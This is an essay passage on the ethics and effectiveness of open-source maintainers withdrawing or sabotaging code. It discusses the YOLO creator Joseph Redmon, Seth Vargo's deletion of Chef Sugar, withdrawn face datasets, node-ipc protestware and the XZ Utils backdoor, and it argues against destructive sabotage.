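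In February 2020 Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He wrote that he loved the work, but "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ...". His announcement was part of a debate about a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that papers must discuss their effects on society. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*, the Toronto professor Roger Grosse had asked for an example of research that somebody should decide not to submit, and Redmon offered his own experience. He also argued that researchers would not develop face recognition if enough of them thought about its likely harms.

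Others continued the work almost at once. In April Alexey Bochkovskiy, a Russian developer, and two researchers in Taiwan published *YOLOv4* (2020). Clark reported in *Import AI 196* that it was around 10 percent more accurate and about 12 percent faster than Redmon's last version. When somebody asked Redmon about the new version, he replied, "doesn't matter what I think!" *YOLOv4* acknowledges ideas from another developer, Glenn Jocher, and links to his version of YOLOv3, so at least two groups were already building on Redmon's code.

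Clark's conclusion from the episode, that some technical progress is inevitable, is too strong, because Redmon left his successors a working program and papers explaining it. His departure shows that a creator who leaves after publishing cannot stop the work. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if he had never released YOLO, though others could have developed one of the several rival detectors compared in the YOLOv3 paper instead.

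Some researchers told Redmon he had made the wrong choice. Kevin Zakka, then a student at Stanford, said he could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness, and others suggested he work only on medical images. Redmon later returned to the field in much the way they suggested, and was working on Ai2's OlmoEarth satellite-image models when Ai2 released them in November 2025. At the launch, he told The AI Economy, in *Ai2 Launches OlmoEarth, an Open AI Platform for Earth Monitoring*, that Ai2 could not work with every organization that asked, so it had built a tool they could use themselves. OlmoEarth's license reportedly bars military use, unlike YOLO's early licenses.

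In April 2026 Redmon gave a keynote at a workshop on AI and peace at the AI conference ICLR in Rio de Janeiro. Redmon (2026), in *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, says the talk summarized his thinking since he left AI research. On the same page he still says he maintains Darknet, the software he wrote to train and run YOLO. In 2020 he gave up only his own research, and drone makers have kept using YOLO-type detectors. But his decision gave other researchers a well-known example of refusal, and it gave his later criticism more weight than it would have had if he had given nothing up.

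### Seth Vargo and Chef

Seth Vargo went further and deleted code that other people were using. He had worked for Chef, an American company whose software sets up and manages large numbers of servers. While there, he wrote Chef Sugar, an add-on that many customers' systems depended on. Motherboard reported that in September 2019 he saw a tweet saying that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used Chef. He checked the claim against online records and spoke to current and former employees. Business Insider put the value of the ICE contract at $95,500 for a year.

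Vargo publicly asked Chef to respond. After 72 hours without an answer, he deleted his code from GitHub and from RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language. He left a notice in the emptied *Chef Sugar* repository offering to restore everything if Chef canceled the contract.

The company's timeline, Chef (2019), shows how little time this gained him:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
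| Thursday 19 September, 7:30 a.m. | Chef receives a report that customers' systems are failing |
| 8:46 a.m. | Engineers trace the failures to the missing packages |
| 10:47 a.m. | Chef publishes renamed copies of the packages |
| 9:00 p.m. | RubyGems accepts that Chef owns the packages |
| Friday 20 September, 11:50 a.m. | RubyGems finishes restoring the originals |

Restoring the original packages took about 28 hours, or about 26 according to Chef's status page. RubyGems sided with Chef because Vargo had written the packages as an employee and had signed an agreement about ownership. The packages' open-source license let anyone republish them regardless of who owned them, and Chef did so within about two hours of finding the cause.

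The company's policy took longer to change. On the day of the outage, chief executive Barry Crist defended the contract in *Chef's Position on Customer Engagement in the Public and Private Sectors* (Crist, 2019). He wrote that he opposed separating migrant families but would work with government institutions whether or not he agreed with their policies. On Monday 23 September he changed his mind. Chef would not renew its contracts with ICE and with Customs and Border Protection, and would give charities an amount equal to its 2019 revenue from both. It would still complete the existing contracts, so the decision did not immediately affect ICE.

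The missing code cannot explain the reversal, because it had been restored three days earlier. Crist credited employees who had argued for the change over the previous year, and GeekWire reported that the controversy had been building for about a week. Vargo's deletion probably helped by making an internal argument public. But the company had staff who agreed with him and a reputation to protect, whereas an army that uses an open-source autopilot has no contract with the maintainers to cancel and may not care what they think.

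When Vargo withdrew his code, systems also failed for customers with no connection to ICE. He had tried asking first, but he gave those customers no warning. A public deadline would have let them keep a copy, though it would also have given Chef time to prepare. Although Vargo had not planned it, the case prompted Ehmke to release the first Hippocratic License three days later.

Package services have become more cautious about letting maintainers delete code. npm, the main service for JavaScript packages, began limiting removals after a developer deleted a tiny package called left-pad in 2016 and broke programs across the web. A service may therefore refuse a maintainer's request to delete a widely used package, or restore the package afterward.

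### Face datasets withdrawn in 2019

The best measurements of withdrawal concern datasets, not software. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about 10 million pictures of faces. DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus, for testing programs that follow a person from one camera to another. Researchers and journalists found that companies involved in mass surveillance had used both datasets, and that the people in them had not consented. Researchers at Microsoft's Asian laboratory had also used MS-Celeb-1M in a paper with colleagues from a Chinese military university. The creators took down both datasets in April 2019.

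Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, tracked what happened next. In December 2020 they collected papers that cited the datasets, altered versions of them, or models trained on them, and found 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M. They sampled about a fifth of each group, spread over the years of publication, and one researcher read the sampled papers to see which data each had used. Including papers for a third dataset, which nobody had withdrawn, the study covered 946 papers.

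| Use in the sampled papers from 2020 | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Models already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

The sample was about a fifth of the papers, so the full totals for 2020 were probably around 365 and 270. Both are underestimates, because the search missed some derivatives and covered only published papers. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier post by the same researchers (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan), counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC's data after its removal.

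The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available on file-sharing and archive sites. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, so in that narrow sense its removal had worked. But 63 of the 73 uses were of a single derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, which others had made by cropping images of people from the video and had not withdrawn. A software project faces the same problem if it deletes its own repository but a popular fork remains available.

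The study can't show how much use the withdrawals prevented, since nobody knows how popular the datasets would otherwise have been. Some of the 2020 papers may also describe research that began before the datasets disappeared. Use may have declined later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. The two searches probably used different methods, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

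Unclear explanations made matters worse. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave nobody an ethical reason to stop using it. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologized in the university's student newspaper for breaking the rules on research with human subjects, but the dataset's website went offline without explanation. People then asked on Reddit where they could find copies. The creators of Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, did better. They used the dataset's website to ask researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

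Peng and colleagues recommend that creators who withdraw a dataset say so clearly, explain why, and make the notice visible wherever copies remain. They also want conferences to require researchers to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. Conferences have influence over researchers, who need to publish, but nobody has similar influence over a drone workshop. Withdrawing software used in weapons would therefore probably have less effect than withdrawing these datasets did.

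A collection of photographs stays useful without maintenance, but a program needs repairs as hardware and other programs change. Once a program is withdrawn, its users will eventually have to make those repairs themselves or find somebody who will, which is easier for a well-funded army than for a small farming cooperative.

### Why sabotage fails

Some maintainers have turned their code into protestware by changing it to carry a political message or to harm users they object to. *Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware* (Cheong, Kula and Treude, 2023) calls the first kind benign and the second malignant.

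The best-known malignant case is node-ipc, a package that helps JavaScript programs exchange data. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, its maintainer added code to versions 10.1.1 and 10.1.2 that checked whether a computer's internet address was in Russia or Belarus. If it was, the code tried to overwrite every file it could reach with a heart symbol. Version 10.1.3 soon followed without the destructive code, and npm no longer offers the two earlier versions. The maintainer also made a separate package, peacenotwar, which only placed a message of peace on the user's desktop.

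An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, and sometimes not even that. It doesn't show whether the owner supports the war. The code could have wiped the files of a Russian opposition group or a Belarusian hospital as easily as those of an arms factory. The Open Source Initiative objected to harming such bystanders, and argued that the damage to trust in open-source software outweighed any benefit. Instead, it suggested using commit messages and issue trackers to send Russian developers accurate news about the war.

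Sabotage is also a poor way to target military users. Army programmers are more likely than hobbyists to keep their own copies of the code and to check changes before installing them. Some military computers have no internet connection. The maintainer of node-ipc advised anyone who disliked the peace message to stay on a version they had reviewed, and a cautious military contractor would do that anyway. People who trust the project and update automatically are the most likely to install a sabotaged version.

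Cheong and colleagues take seriously the argument that sabotage draws attention a polite message never would, but they ask what would happen if every maintainer did it. npm then held more than 2.2 million packages, and sabotage on that scale could disrupt software that hospitals run. Their test doesn't rule out benign protest, such as a notice expressing solidarity with a cause. It does rule out deleting a stranger's files, because no maintainer could accept a world in which everyone did that.

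Sabotaging robotics code can physically hurt people. Suppose an autopilot's maintainer secretly added code that shut off the motors inside a war zone. The armies there would find it after the first few crashes and remove it from their forks. Until the project warned everyone, drones carrying medicine or searching for mines could still fall on people. The maintainer could also face prosecution, since deliberately damaging other people's computers is a crime in many countries, including the United States. Liability disclaimers in a license are unlikely to protect someone who intended the harm.

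Righetti and Boulanin list geofencing, which stops a robot from operating in certain places, among legitimate safeguards. If the limit is openly documented, users know about it before they use the software and can choose another program. But anyone can delete it from open-source code, so it works mainly against careless users.

### What withdrawal can achieve

Withdrawing code reliably ends a maintainer's part in later versions. Under Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, each release is a separate contribution, so a maintainer who stops publishing contributes nothing more, even though earlier versions stay in use. This can be reason enough to withdraw for someone who finds the work unbearable. But an individual maintainer can usually get the same result by resigning, which leaves the code available to others.

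Withdrawing code can also send a public signal. The signal is more effective if the maintainer names the use, gives the evidence and tells a specific person or organization what to change, as Vargo did. If a repository disappears without explanation, people may think it was an accident. A page at the old address with the reason, the license and the last version number prevents that confusion and lets other researchers study systems built on the code.

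The third possible benefit is delay, which depends on how many copies exist. Suppose a project publishes a trained model for following people through crowds, and the next day a contributor reports that a police unit known for persecuting dissidents plans to use it. If twelve people have downloaded the model and no one has built on it, removing it could set the unit back by months, and the maintainers can ask the downloaders they know to delete their copies. If the report arrives three years later, when the model is in hundreds of products, removing it will barely delay the unit.

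Even an early removal takes care, because deleting a file from the newest version of a repository leaves it in the project's history, where anyone can retrieve it. The maintainers also have to rewrite that history, remove old releases and packages, and ask the hosting service to clear its stored copies. Commits may still be reachable through forks on GitHub. Announcing the removal before this work is finished would alert the police unit to copy the code while it is still available.

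Withdrawing code affects every user, not just the one whose use prompted it. When only one component is the problem, maintainers can stop developing that component and keep fixing the rest.

Maintainers who want to leave a widely used project can protect its civilian users by announcing a departure date, publishing a last round of security fixes and choosing successors carefully. In 2024 an engineer found a hidden backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program included in many versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years helping its overworked maintainer and had gained the authority to publish releases. An intelligence service would have good reason to try the same with an autopilot that its enemy's army uses. The most eager volunteer may therefore be the wrong person to trust, and it may be safer to hand the project to several established contributors or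 an experienced steward, or to mark it clearly as unmaintained.
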